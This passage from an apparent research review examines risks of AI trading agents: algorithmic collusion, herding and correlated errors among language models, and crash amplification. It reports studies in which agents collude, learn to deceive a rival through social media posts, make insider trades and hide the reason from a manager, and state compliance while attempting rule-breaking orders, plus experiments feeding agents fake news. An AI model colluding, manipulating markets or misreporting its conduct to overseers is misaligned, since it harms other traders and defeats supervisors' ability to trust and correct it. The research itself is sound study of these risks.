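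Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. Almost all the studies that captured messages between agents did so inside one firm's system or a simulation. Public blockchains could partly fill this gap, because anyone can verify the trades of agents in contests such as Alpha Arena, but none of the reviewed studies had used that data to measure whether the agents traded together.

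Checking each agent separately does not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues describe a lending simulation in which every agent passed its own fairness check, yet the agents as a whole disadvantaged one group.

### Whether a firm needs an explanation

Human traders are opaque too. Hall pointed out that when people are predictable, others understand how they react, not how to interpret their brain activity. Trading records do not show why people traded either. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) reports that investors researched a stock more before they traded it, but they may have done the research because they already intended to trade.

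An agent is easier to examine than a human trader in one respect, because investigators can rerun its decision 100 times with one headline changed. But colleagues can learn a trader's habits over years, while a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, so what people have learned about the agent may no longer apply.

A firm can test an agent's results without being able to explain them. *LiveTradeBench* delayed agents' decisions by several days and found that performance got worse, which suggests that the agents were responding to current market conditions rather than guessing. Tests like this work best for situations that come up often and can miss rare, large losses. An explanation would be most valuable for those losses, because it could reveal before a crash that a strategy was in effect selling crash insurance.

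Firms that pass machine-learned signals to simpler trading code avoid part of the problem. The signals can also come from simpler methods. Hall cited an AFM survey in which Dutch trading firms mostly used linear and logistic regression, whose weights people can read, rather than neural networks.

Suppose the code holds 100 shares for each point of a signal that runs from −10 to 10, where negative numbers mean a short position. If the signal flips from 10 to −10 for no good reason, the code sells 2,000 shares. Perhaps nobody knows why the signal flipped, but the firm knew in advance that a single flip could not trigger a larger sale. In exchange for that limit, the firm gives up the flexibility of an LLM agent, which could decide that the situation called for a different trade. The firm also can't tell from simple code why a signal makes money, and the profit could come from breaking market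 rules.

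## Agents that collude, manipulate prices or break rules for profit

Firms usually reward a trading agent for its own profit, sometimes adjusted for risk, without accounting for harm to others. Hall distinguished between a neural network that fails to do what its developers asked and one that does exactly what they asked when the request was a mistake. An agent told only to make money may do so in ways that damage the market, even though nobody at the firm wanted that.

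### A trader that gains from shocks

Hall's second hypothetical agent, "Flo", pays little attention to what an asset is worth and studies what other traders will do next. If Flo expects heavy selling, it sells too, even when the asset is already underpriced. This pushes the price further from its fair value. Many human traders do the same, and high-frequency programs already try to predict other traders' next orders.

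A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts a value trader like Val, but Flo can profit from it. Hall asked why an agent that benefits from such shifts would not try to make them larger or more frequent. Suppose Flo earns $2,000 on each of 249 calm days and $2 million on one turbulent day. That day brings in 80% of the year's profit, so it would strongly influence what Flo learns. If Flo deepened a price fall that day by selling into it, training would reinforce the selling. A supervisor watching Flo on the other 249 days might see nothing wrong.

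Flo, like Val, was a thought experiment. Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Researchers have studied collusion more closely than the other two dangers.

### Why two traders would hold back

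The main experiments come from Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In each round of their simulated market, a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, trades once and then pays out its true value. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators, two of them in the main experiments, know the true value.
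- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- Insensitive investors ignore news about the asset, and simply buy more when the price is below its long-run average value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent what. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding unwanted assets against the error in the price.

Each speculator earns the difference between value and price on every unit it buys. Its own buying and its rival's both raise the price.

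In an invented round without noise traders, the asset is worth $11.20, the price starts at $10.00, and every 100 shares the two speculators buy raise the price they both pay by $0.10.

| What the speculators do | A buys | B buys | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 400 | 400 | $10.80 | $160 | $160 |
| Act as a cartel | 300 | 300 | $10.60 | $180 | $180 |
| A breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | $10.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

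When both buy 400 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone. Both would earn more by buying 300, but then either could earn even more by secretly buying 450 while the other keeps to 300. The cartel lasts only if cheating reduces the cheater's later profits. Speculator A gains an extra $22.50 by cheating once, but if two rounds of ordinary competition follow, it earns $20 less in each than it would have under the cartel.

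The cartel also makes the price less informative. It ends $0.60 below the asset's true value, compared with $0.40 under competition.

### How the programs learned to collude

Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with an estimate for every combination of situation and order size. A situation consisted of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible true values in each round and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. The programs could not communicate and had no information about who they were trading against or how the market set its prices.

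After each round, a program updated the entry it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The researchers set α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. If an entry stood at 1,000 and the latest round gave an estimate of 960, the entry would fall to 999.6. The programs began by choosing orders at random, then gradually shifted to whichever order had the highest estimate. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate simulations, and each simulation ran until none of its programs had changed strategy for a million rounds.

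The researchers measured collusion on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In a market with little noise trading and many insensitive investors, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. These figures are consistent because a full cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than competing speculators, as with the $180 and $160 in the table. In that example, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to each speculator buying 350 shares and earning $175, about 9% more than under competition. The price would then end $0.50 below the true value, a pricing error 25% larger than under competition.

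The programs reached this result by punishing each other. When noise traders are few, the last price shows fairly clearly whether both programs held back. The programs learned this strategy in stages rather than by reasoning. While their orders were random, large ones seemed best. Once both programs placed large orders every round, profits were poor and the estimated profits from large orders fell. Small orders then began to look better after rounds with only moderate price moves, and they led to more such rounds because small orders move the price only moderately. After a big price move, both programs still placed large orders, which served as the punishment.

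To confirm this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order to the noise trading. Neither program reacted when the order was about 0.25% of a program's usual order, but at 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount for all three sizes, and somewhat more aggressively in the round after. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, it gained for a round, and then both earned less than usual. When the programs could no longer see the last price, their extra profit fell to zero. That is strong evidence that punishment kept profits up in this market.

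With heavy noise trading, the last price reveals little about a rival, so punishment cannot work. The programs still earned more than competing speculators would, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns $20 on average but swings between a $120 gain and an $80 loss, while a small order reliably earns $10. After a run of losses, a program lowers its estimate of the large order's profit and stops using it, so the estimate is never corrected. After a run of gains, it keeps using the large order until the estimate falls back to $20. Because only the underestimates persist, both programs move towards small orders.

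When the researchers forced a program to place a larger order in this market, the program earned more, its rival did not respond, and the program immediately returned to the smaller order. They call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through biased learning "artificial stupidity". As noise trading increased, Δ fell while punishment was the main cause of collusion, then rose once biased learning became the main cause. In markets with few insensitive investors, biased learning caused the collusion at every level of noise trading.

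The next table shows average profits and losses in the model's own units. The market maker roughly breaks even in every case.

| Market | Each program | Insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many insensitive investors, little noise | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Many insensitive investors, heavy noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many insensitive investors, extreme noise | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
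| Few insensitive investors, some noise | +0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because the programs know the asset's value and the other traders do not. In the low-noise market, the model implies that competing speculators would earn about 49 each, so collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108 that investors lose. Across the simulations, more collusion also meant lower liquidity and less accurate prices, however the programs had come to collude.

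### Would real trading agents do the same?

High profits alone are weak evidence of collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) makes this point about power trading, where profits can exceed the competitive level for reasons unrelated to coordination. The punishment result holds up against this objection because the researchers saw the programs retaliate. The learning-bias result is more vulnerable to it. Dou and colleagues accept that this result might not count as collusion under the stricter criteria of earlier research on pricing programs, but the traders on the other side pay about the same either way.

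Q-learning is also much simpler than the systems a large firm could build. The evidence so far suggests that better learners would still collude rather than discover that competing is profitable. When Dou and colleagues gave their programs past order flows or longer price histories, collusion through punishment grew stronger. At a 2026 European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal, Goldstein presented a follow-up in which the programs could plan ahead. They learned to buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, ending it in something like a crash.

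Goldstein argued that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on human volunteers. That seems right for firms that use similar algorithms, but it applies less to the Dutch trading firms in the AFM's survey, which mostly used simple regressions.

Training time is a more serious obstacle. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, 50 billion rounds would take about 8,500 years, and even at one per millisecond they would take more than eight. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such systems in simulated markets before using them. But their two programs learned by trading against each other, whereas rival firms would train their programs separately. A program may have learned to punish a partner that responds in a particular way, and another firm's program may respond differently.

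Real markets also have far more than two informed traders. When the researchers raised the number from two to nine in the low-noise market, Δ fell with each added trader from about four onwards. But the reward for colluding grows with the number of traders. In the simplified market of the $10 asset, a full cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors, while a cartel of nine earns 2.8 times as much as nine competitors. Nine traders that captured a tenth of the possible gain would raise their profits by 18%. Adding traders therefore makes collusion harder but not necessarily less profitable, at least until newcomers see the profits and start trading too.

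LLM agents avoid the training problem because they start with knowledge of prices, rivals and cartels drawn from text. Ren and colleagues describe several experiments in which such agents colluded. Pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled above the competitive level without being told to, and small changes in the wording of their prompts moved prices up or down. In another study, agents that competed over quantities divided the markets between them. When researchers used software to optimise agents' prompts, prices were stable and close to the monopoly level, and the strategy also worked in markets new to the agents.

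*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) is the closest of these experiments to a financial exchange. Language models acted as the buyers and the sellers of a metal, and each could trade one lot per round and add one note to its memory. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. They also colluded less when told about regulatory oversight and more when an authority figure pressured them.

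Groups of sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude than groups using the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers significantly more readily than GPT-4.1 did. Both models are now old, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the tendency to collude differs between models. Findings about one model therefore may not apply to its successors.

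In these LLM experiments, sellers could see or infer what their rivals charged. None of the experiments had a stock market's mix of hidden information, random orders and market makers, which determined whether the Q-learning programs could punish one another. LLM agents can clearly collude in small, simple markets. In financial markets, collusion is most plausible for thinly traded assets with a handful of informed firms, and it is still mostly conjecture for heavily traded stocks.

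### Changing what other traders believe

The bubble in Goldstein's follow-up came from trades alone. An agent that can publish text can also move a price by influencing the people and programs that read that text.

Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which one trader, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled a language model that posted on a social media feed. Another trader bought and sold according to the mood of the feed. The first trader learned to steer the second through the posts, and its profit rose by about 50%.

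The victim in this simulation followed a simple rule that the other trader had time to learn. In a large market, better-informed traders could notice that the posts did not match the facts and trade against the false price, which would shrink the manipulator's gain. People running such a scheme might also have to post for a long time before anyone listened. But real funds trade on sentiment. The result matters mainly because the trader learned to deceive from a reward for profit.

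Experiments suggest that LLM agents would be fairly easy to influence. In one that Ren and colleagues cite, researchers fed a trading agent fake financial news. The agent took 69% of the false items into account, and 27% of them changed what it traded. In another, pricing agents responded when a rival changed how it presented market data, even though the numbers stayed the same. People designed these attacks, so the experiments show that agents can be influenced in these ways, but not that a trading agent would discover how to do so unaided.

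### Breaking a rule the agent has been told

Unlike the Q-learning programs, an LLM agent can read the law. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would obey it. The model played a stock trader under pressure to perform at a simulated company. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it then received an insider tip about a profitable trade.

According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 used the tip in most runs and usually concealed why it had made the trade when it reported to its manager. Instructions made the illegal trades much less common, and the strongest one, which told the model not to trade illegally, brought the rate almost to zero. A small remaining rate could still matter to a firm with many agents. If one opportunity in 1,000 led to an illegal trade and the firm's agents met 50,000 such opportunities a year, they would make 50 illegal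 trades a year.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its behaviour in 2023 is weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same. More recent tests have examined other kinds of rule-breaking. *ReguSim*, one of the studies in Ren and colleagues' survey, separately recorded what an agent said, what order it attempted, whether automatic controls blocked the order, and what a market monitor would have seen. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant sometimes attempted orders that broke the rules.

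In another study from the survey, researchers tried to get agents to approve 36 unauthorised financial actions. An agent with no rules in its prompt accepted all 36, and one with the rules written out accepted 20. The researchers built these cases to test a mechanism, so the numbers don't predict how often a deployed agent would fail. Still, written rules seem to be a weak defence against someone trying to get round them.

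There is less evidence of agents concealing their conduct when trading real money. In one test during Alpha Arena, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. Anyone who relies on an agent's explanations should be wary of such a mismatch, but it is much less serious than concealing a crime.

Hall was cautiously optimistic that agents could learn to respect market rules. He pointed to a 2022 paper in which Anthropic trained a language model to follow a written "constitution", and suggested that firms could include the regulator's rule book in a trading agent's training. They would have to repeat the training so that the agent kept following the rules as it adapted to new markets, and test whether it valued compliance or only avoided getting caught. This is hard to test because an agent that only avoided getting caught would try to look compliant, as GPT-4 did when it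 gave its manager false reports.

### Proving agreement or intent

In the opinion piece *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in Dou and colleagues' 44 pages. He argued that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if any one of them could briefly gain at the others' expense by departing from the shared strategy.

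Brown's reading is close to how the authorities work. Dou and colleagues note that competition enforcement looks for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, partly because people usually have to talk to keep a cartel going. US competition law applies to collusion in financial markets, but traders also communicate for good reasons, and legal conversations are already hard to tell from illegal ones. With two Q-learning programs, investigators would have only tables of numbers to examine, not conversations.

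An investigator could instead use the researchers' own tests to examine how the programs behave. If one program places a larger order for a single round and the other retaliates, or if the extra profit disappears once neither can see the last price, they are probably colluding through punishment. These tests would require copies of both firms' programs and a realistic simulated market, because too many other things affect the price in live trading. They would not help with the learning bias, in which the programs don't retaliate but each trades more cautiously than it should. An authority would then have to make the unusual accusation that a firm bought too little.

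LLM agents leave more evidence, but it can point falsely to collusion or away from it. In Lee and Park's pricing experiment, the model that colluded most openly stated an aim of cooperating, a record that would be useful to a prosecutor. GPT-5's reasoning was accurate, but it kept its prices high. Ren and colleagues conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

Manipulation cases run into a similar problem. US law defines *spoofing* as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes. The trader that learned to steer its rival through social media posts was rewarded for profit and given no plan by its developers, so an investigation might find no person who meant to deceive anyone. Hall said that British regulators already hold trading managers to the conduct rules, and that managers will answer for any harmful conduct by their algorithms. An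 investigator there would therefore know whom to pursue, but would still have to show what that person meant to do if the offence is defined by intent. If the case depends on what the firm knew or intended, a firm with a very profitable agent has a reason not to look closely at how the agent makes money.

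## Whether AI agents trade alike

Trading agents can act together without colluding. If many firms build agents on the same few language models and give them the same news, the agents may reach the same conclusion and place the same trade at the same time. This concern motivated *Project Logos* (2026), a research project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

*Herding* means traders making the same trade at the same time. One trader may copy another, for instance by buying because the price is rising, even though it had concluded from its own research that the stock was poor. Or two traders may reason alike, interpreting the same report the same way and both buying, though neither knows that the other exists. Hiding traders' orders from one another would reduce copying but would not prevent herding by agents that reason alike. Some researchers use "herding"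 only for copying, so a study that finds little herding may not have tested for similar reasoning.

### How many independent traders a crowd is worth

A simple formula converts similarity into a number of independent traders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of traders and r is the correlation between any two traders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number is how many independent traders would give an equally reliable average opinion.

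Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to small open models that bet on the answers to quiz questions. When copies of the same model answered separately, r averaged about 0.68 across four model families. Ten such forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 1.5, which is the limit because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. In the simulated betting market, ten copies of one model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

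Those quiz questions deal with common misconceptions, and models trained on similar text are especially likely to get such questions wrong together. Their trading decisions could be less correlated.

Correlation also increases the net amount that a group of agents buys or sells. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell 100 shares, with either equally likely. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance that other traders have to absorb is about 3,200 shares. If the correlation between any two agents' orders is 0.68, the typical imbalance is about 82,000 shares.

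### Agents that ignore the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. It repeated a 2009 laboratory study in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that would be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They traded one at a time and could see all earlier trades, and the price adjusted after each trade.

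Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Each run used copies of a single model. Before every trade, the agents had to state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. An agent that would buy in both cases was ignoring its own information.

| Version of the experiment | Professionals who followed their own signal | AI agents that followed their own signal |
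|---|---|---|
| Following the signal is always best | 46% | 61% |
| Copying others is sometimes best | 51% | 97% |

In the first version, the agents ignored the signal in about 9% of their decisions, and each time they traded against the crowd. In the second, they never copied the crowd, although copying would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions.

This independence was partly a mistake. In one round, other traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 worked out that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But the earlier purchases suggested that other traders had received good signals. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 on average with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way.

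Hansen and Lee tried to correct that mistake, as a firm would want to. When the prompt told the agents at which points copying was the best choice, they copied in 47% of their decisions, though it was best in 82%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Telling agents only to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits made little difference. No firm could give such precise advice about when to copy, because none knows in advance when copying will be profitable. But a firm could train an agent on its profits, and the agent could learn to copy.

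In a later draft, Hansen and Lee (2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading based on these results. With the ordinary agents, the price soon settled at the asset's true value. With agents that could identify when to copy, the price usually reached that value even faster, but in a few runs the copying began with wrong signals and the price ended far from it.

All four models are now old, and although other traders did not sway them, other sources of opinion might. Ren and colleagues cite Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had put in their prompts. If agents ignore one another's orders but all follow the same analyst's ratings, they will still make the same trade.

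### Agents that make the same mistakes

One variation of Hansen and Lee's experiment shows how agents can act alike without copying one another. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Every Claude 3.5 agent then got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. The newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

A better model may avoid an error like that and still resemble other good models more closely. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models what they would trade in 64 invented market situations. Any competent trader buys when the price is well below the asset's value, so the researchers subtracted the part of each decision that this gap explained and compared what was left.

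The remainders were more alike when both models in a pair scored higher on general tests of capability. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 48% to 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the capability test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. Averaging over any number of models could cut the variance of the remainder by at most about half, which is roughly what averaging two independent traders would do.

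This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Less capable models may also be more erratic, which would lower the correlation between them even if they reasoned in much the same way.

Begin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model before and after *preference optimisation*, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers that raters prefer. This training raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 78% and the correlation between its copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75.

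Using different models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Ross and colleagues found that a shared company matters little, which is compatible with this result because they did not compare copies of the same model. A group of firms that all use one model would probably gain from switching to several, but it may not matter much whether those come from one company or four.

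### A near-unanimous "buy"

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) used live prices and daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. The models did not communicate with each other. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy.

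These figures overstate how much the models agreed. Zhang did not count "hold" as a call. Gemini made only 685 calls, so all three models can have made a call together at most 685 times, and no more than about 30 of those cases can have included a "sell". DeepSeek made 205 "sell" calls, so at least about 175 of them must have come when another model made no call. The high correlation also follows almost automatically from the models' optimism, since models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together.

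The models all made the mistake of continuing to recommend purchases, including during a sell-off in October and November when the Nasdaq-100 fell by nearly 20%. This differs from the usual fear that AI agents will all rush to sell, but agents that have all bought the same shares may later have to sell them together. The evidence is limited to recommendations, rather than trades, from one person's system.

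### A mix of models is not a mix of orders

Even if firms use several models, only the agents that decide to trade affect the price. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They changed the wording of company announcements and recorded which agents placed orders.

With a factual announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents traded in 14% of their opportunities and placed 17.5% of all orders. With the same models in the market but an announcement that also explained the layoffs, the Mistral agents traded in 75% of their opportunities and placed 57.4% of all orders. Across the runs, the agents went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

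The researchers then ran a preregistered study of six other events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts. On average, this shifted 21% of the trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the study with different wording. The family that gained depended on the event and often on the wording, so a regulator could not have predicted it from a list of the models in use.

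Mixing models still makes one-sided trading much less likely. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, every order was a buy in markets with only Mistral agents and a sell in markets with only Qwen agents. In mixed markets, the orders all went one way in only 4 of 30 runs. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

### When agreement improves prices

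Agreement among agents is not harmful in itself. If a stock is worth $120 and trades at $100, a thousand agents that all buy it will correct the price faster than a thousand that disagree.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Language-model agents received an imperfect estimate of the value and traded alongside noise traders, who traded at random. As agents replaced more of the noise traders, the average gap between price and value shrank. This happened with all three models tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

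The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments in each round, all claiming the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that saw an estimate of 120 and a price of 100 should have bought. If it believed the comments, it would put the value at about 96 (120 / 1.25) and sell. When only language-model agents traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

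This was a severe test because every agent received the commentary in every round, with its instruction to trade on the lower estimate. The market also had no informed traders who had missed the commentary and could profit by correcting the price. A real rumour would reach some traders late, and others would not believe it. Still, the experiment shows that the same agents can make prices more or less accurate depending on what they read.

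Language models also used less varied strategies than people did in a laboratory market described in *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025). This type of experiment is known for producing bubbles among human volunteers. The traders know enough about the asset to calculate its value, yet people often push the price far above it and then cause a crash. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, which is consistent with their similar strategies, because agents that all calculate the same correct value have little reason to pay more. In a real market nobody knows the correct value, and agents that all made the same error in estimating it could create a bubble.

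Other simulations have produced bubbles. In TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 agents described by Ren and colleagues, optimism spread among the agents until their expectation of rising prices drove prices up.

### Instructions and goals

In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which every language-model agent ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions. A "value investor" bought when the price was below the stock's value and sold when it was above. A "momentum trader" paid more attention to recent price changes. The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. Agents running on the same model can therefore make opposite trades, and two firms that write similar instructions may end up making similar trades without knowing it.

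In two of the tests, the stock was worth $28, based on its dividends and the interest rate. When trading started at $14, the price rose towards $28. When it started at $56, the price was still far too high after 15 rounds. This may be due more to the prompts than to the model being bad at correcting bubbles, because two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic.

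In the 2025 paper *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*, Lopez-Lira says that strategies from language models show "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". The paper describes this as a risk but does not measure the correlation.

Varying the prompt seems to reduce similarity most when it changes the agent's method. Hansen and Lee gave agents different personalities, including that of a human driven partly by greed and fear, but the agents traded much as before. Begin and colleagues assigned ten agents different ways of approaching a question, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. This made the ten agents equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, up from about 1.6, a small gain.

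An instruction to be different may not work either. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play a game in which each chose one of two sides and the less popular side won. Some used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest used a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player had a small advantage over the others. The advantage vanished with two or three Pro players. When there were six, they tended to choose the same side, so they did worse than the Flash-Lite players. Giving each player a private random number, which it could have used to break the pattern, did not restore the advantage, and the players mostly ignored the number.

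This was a small pilot with one pair of models, and traders in a stock market profit from being right as well as from being different. But the pilot shows why self-interest may not produce variety. Each firm has a reason to choose the best model available, and it usually cannot see how many competitors have done the same.

### Why the experiments disagree

Ross and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They divide the variation in agents' trades, after removing the sensible response to a mispriced asset, into three parts: M comes from the model, S from surroundings that all agents share, such as the news, and U is unique to each agent. The correlation between two agents is then

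- (M + S) / (M + S + U) if they use the same model;
- S / (M + S + U) if they use different models.

If M is 28% of the total, S is 40% and U is 32%, the formulas give correlations of 0.68 and 0.40, which match those Begin and colleagues measured. In their quiz, S would have been mainly knowledge common to all the models, but the arithmetic is the same if S comes from a shared news feed.

| What the agents share | Correlation | What 1,000 agents are worth |
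|---|---|---|
| Model and information | 0.68 | 1.5 independent traders |
| Information only | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Model only | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,000 |

Removing only one of the two shared influences helps very little. For 1,000 agents to be equivalent to even 100 independent traders, the correlation between them would have to be below 0.01.

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, which made S small, and looked for copying. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, which made S very large. Both results can be right, and which one applies depends on which experiment real trading resembles more. An agent inside a bank that reads the bank's own research and client orders is closer to Hansen and Lee's agents, while a retail customer's agent that reads public headlines is closer to those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee acknowledge in their 2026 draft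 that if AI also interprets the news for traders, the traders' signals will become more alike and the market more correlated.

Whether agents copy others also depends on their goal. The agents in the herding experiment acted independently by default but copied others when their prompt stated that copying would be profitable. Firms that tune agents for profit could therefore lead them to copy.

Shared sources can also be hard to see from outside. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms (2026)* describes trading managers that were built on four model families but all delegated research to the same few models. One of these, GPT-5.5, accounted for about 60% of the recorded research steps. A survey covering only the models that made the final decisions would have missed this overlap.

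### What nobody has measured in a live market

The closest evidence from real trading concerns people who use chatbots. ChatGPT sometimes fails without warning, for reasons unrelated to the stock market, so researchers can compare trading during outages with trading at other times. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT normally speeds this up. The paper also presents a theoretical model in which wider use first makes prices more accurate, then less accurate as users' errors become more alike. The outage results support the predicted gain in accuracy more directly than the later loss.

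Other studies of ChatGPT users do find signs of similar trading. Interactive Brokers summarises a 2026 preprint in which Xiaoxue He uses ChatGPT outages to argue that the chatbot synchronises the beliefs and trades of retail investors. Zhang cites another study in which orders for hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. In both cases people could still reject the advice or act on it later. Autonomous agents might trade more alike because no person reviews each trade, or less alike if their owners give them different instructions.

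Project Logos, which BIS is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, should add a more controlled comparison. In a simulated market, portfolio managers built on language models will allocate money alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to study how the language-model managers interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to the project's poster, they will also examine whether the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. In its June 2026 update, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

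Even a good simulation cannot show which models, prompts and data feeds firms use. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied a standard measure of herding to live trading by AI agents, although such measures have existed for decades. The best known, by the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, compares the share of traders in a stock who are buying with the share across all stocks, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If half of all agents' trades are normally purchases, but 80 of the 100 agents trading one stock are buying it, the difference is 30 percentage points. Chance would account for about 4 of those, leaving a score of about 26.

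To calculate this for AI agents, researchers would need to know which accounts belong to agents. Even then, the score would be the same whether the 80 buyers copied one another or all trusted the same false headline.

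## How automated selling becomes a crash, and how losses spread

Agents that trade alike are most dangerous when they sell because the price is falling. Each sale pushes the price down a little more and prompts further sales, so the total fall can be many times larger than the initial shock.

Suppose each 1% fall sets off a further fall of g%. A first fall of 2% leads to another of 2g%, then one of 2g²%, and so on. As long as g is below 1, these falls add up to

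total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

| g | What a 2% fall becomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 40% |

Raising g from 0 to 0.5 adds two percentage points to the fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 20. If g reaches 1, each round of selling lowers the price at least as much as the one before, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

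### What raises g

The size of g depends on how much the agents own, how strongly they react, how similar they are and how thin the market is:

g = H × s × b / D

H is the value of the stock that agents hold, and s is the fraction of it they trade in response to a 1% fall. b measures how one-sided that trading is, from 0, when buying and selling are equal in value, to 1, when all the trades are sales. D is the amount of net selling that lowers the price by 1%, so it is small in a thin market.

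Leverage has a large effect on s. When a fund's positions are worth five times its capital, a 1% fall in their value cuts its capital by 5%, which raises its leverage. To return to five times leverage, the fund has to sell about 4% of its positions. At ten times leverage, it has to sell about 9%.

Suppose agents with five times leverage hold $500 million of a stock, all of them sell when it falls, and $40 million of net selling lowers the price by 1%. Then g is 500 × 0.04 × 1 / 40, or 0.5. Small changes to this invented market make a large difference:

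| Market | g | What a 2% fall becomes |
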